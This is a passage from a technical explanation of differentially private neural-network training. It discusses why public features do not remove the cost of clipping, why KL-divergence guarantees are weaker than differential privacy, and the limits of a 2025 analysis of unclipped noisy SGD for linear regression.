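A second trainable layer brings the original problem back. In the X-ray experiment, Knolle and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained two layers on top of it, so they still had to clip. Privacy lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points, so public features do not keep the loss small on every task.

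The guarantee covers only the private records. It does not protect people whose data trained the frozen network, and it fails for anyone whose record was in both datasets.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study a related model with random features instead of public ones. They also describe their result as "privacy for free", but in a different sense from Wang and colleagues (2015). In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, the accuracy lost to privacy vanishes as the problem grows, but the algorithm still adds noise to protect privacy. Wang and colleagues call privacy free because sampling already requires the noise, though the samples may be less accurate than the analyst would like.

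### Weaker promises without a bound

Some analyses do without any limit on the largest possible gradient. One way is to replace the worst case by an average over the run. For full batches, let Δₖ be the difference between the gradients of the original record and its replacement at the parameters of step k. One update then shifts the result by (h/2) · ‖Δₖ‖ against noise with standard deviation √h. Adding up the expected log-ratio between the two runs gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

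KL = (1/8) · Σ hₖ · E‖Δₖ‖².

If every difference had the maximum length, 2G, this would equal μ²/2, the value for a Gaussian mechanism. The formula depends only on the average squared length, which can be finite even when no bound G exists. Ge and colleagues use the same decomposition to bound test error, but they replace the second run with one that ignores the data.

In the two-weight network with 60,000 identical records, a run near the peak at a = w ≈ 3.3 has ‖Δ‖² ≈ 22 if the replacement record has the opposite label. Over a Langevin time of 0.033, the KL divergence is about 0.09. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two runs is then at most 0.21, so an attacker cannot get both error rates below 39%.

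This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because an average can hide rare but large privacy losses. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows one run in a thousand to produce an output that is e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely under one dataset as under the other. Differential privacy with a δ of 0.00001 and a moderate ε rules this out. The average also has to be small for every permitted dataset, but the value of 0.09 holds for one pair. In 2023, Jiayuan Ye and colleagues proved a KL bound for wide, fully connected networks, which extends the approach beyond such toy examples, but the guarantee is still weaker than differential privacy.

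The earlier result of Şimşekli and colleagues on heavy-tailed noise also needs no gradient bound, but its δ is too large to protect individuals.

In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) try to compute the privacy loss of unclipped training instead of bounding it. They study a single pass through the data for linear regression with squared loss and a penalty on large parameters. The number of parameters is comparable to the number of records, and the noise scales with the step size as in DP-SGD.

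The proof replaces the algorithm with a continuous random motion that is easier to analyse. After one simplification, the parameters follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance at every moment. The differing record is used once, and its update changes the mean and covariance by a known amount. Later updates shrink the difference, and a formula gives the Rényi loss between the two resulting distributions. Averaging over the record's random place in the shuffled order then bounds the loss for the whole pass.

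Lin and colleagues prove that the real algorithm and the continuous motion have matching prediction error when there are many parameters. This doesn't establish privacy, because two algorithms can predict equally well and leak different amounts. Lin and colleagues also conjecture that the parameter distributions match, and support this with a simulation of 1,000 parameters and 1,500 records. Even a proof of the conjecture might not establish privacy, since distributions can become very similar overall and still differ in the rare outcomes that determine ε when δ is small.

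In their experiment, unclipped training had the lowest prediction error and a smaller privacy loss than clipped training with similar error. However, the comparison is biased towards unclipped training, because they used the proven upper bound of Ye and Shokri for clipped training but the approximation for unclipped training. They also evaluated the approximation only on the pairs of records from the dataset that looked most revealing, and a record from outside the dataset could leak more. The method estimates the privacy loss for linear regression, which may help an analyst plan a run, but it cannot prove a bound on the run's privacy loss.
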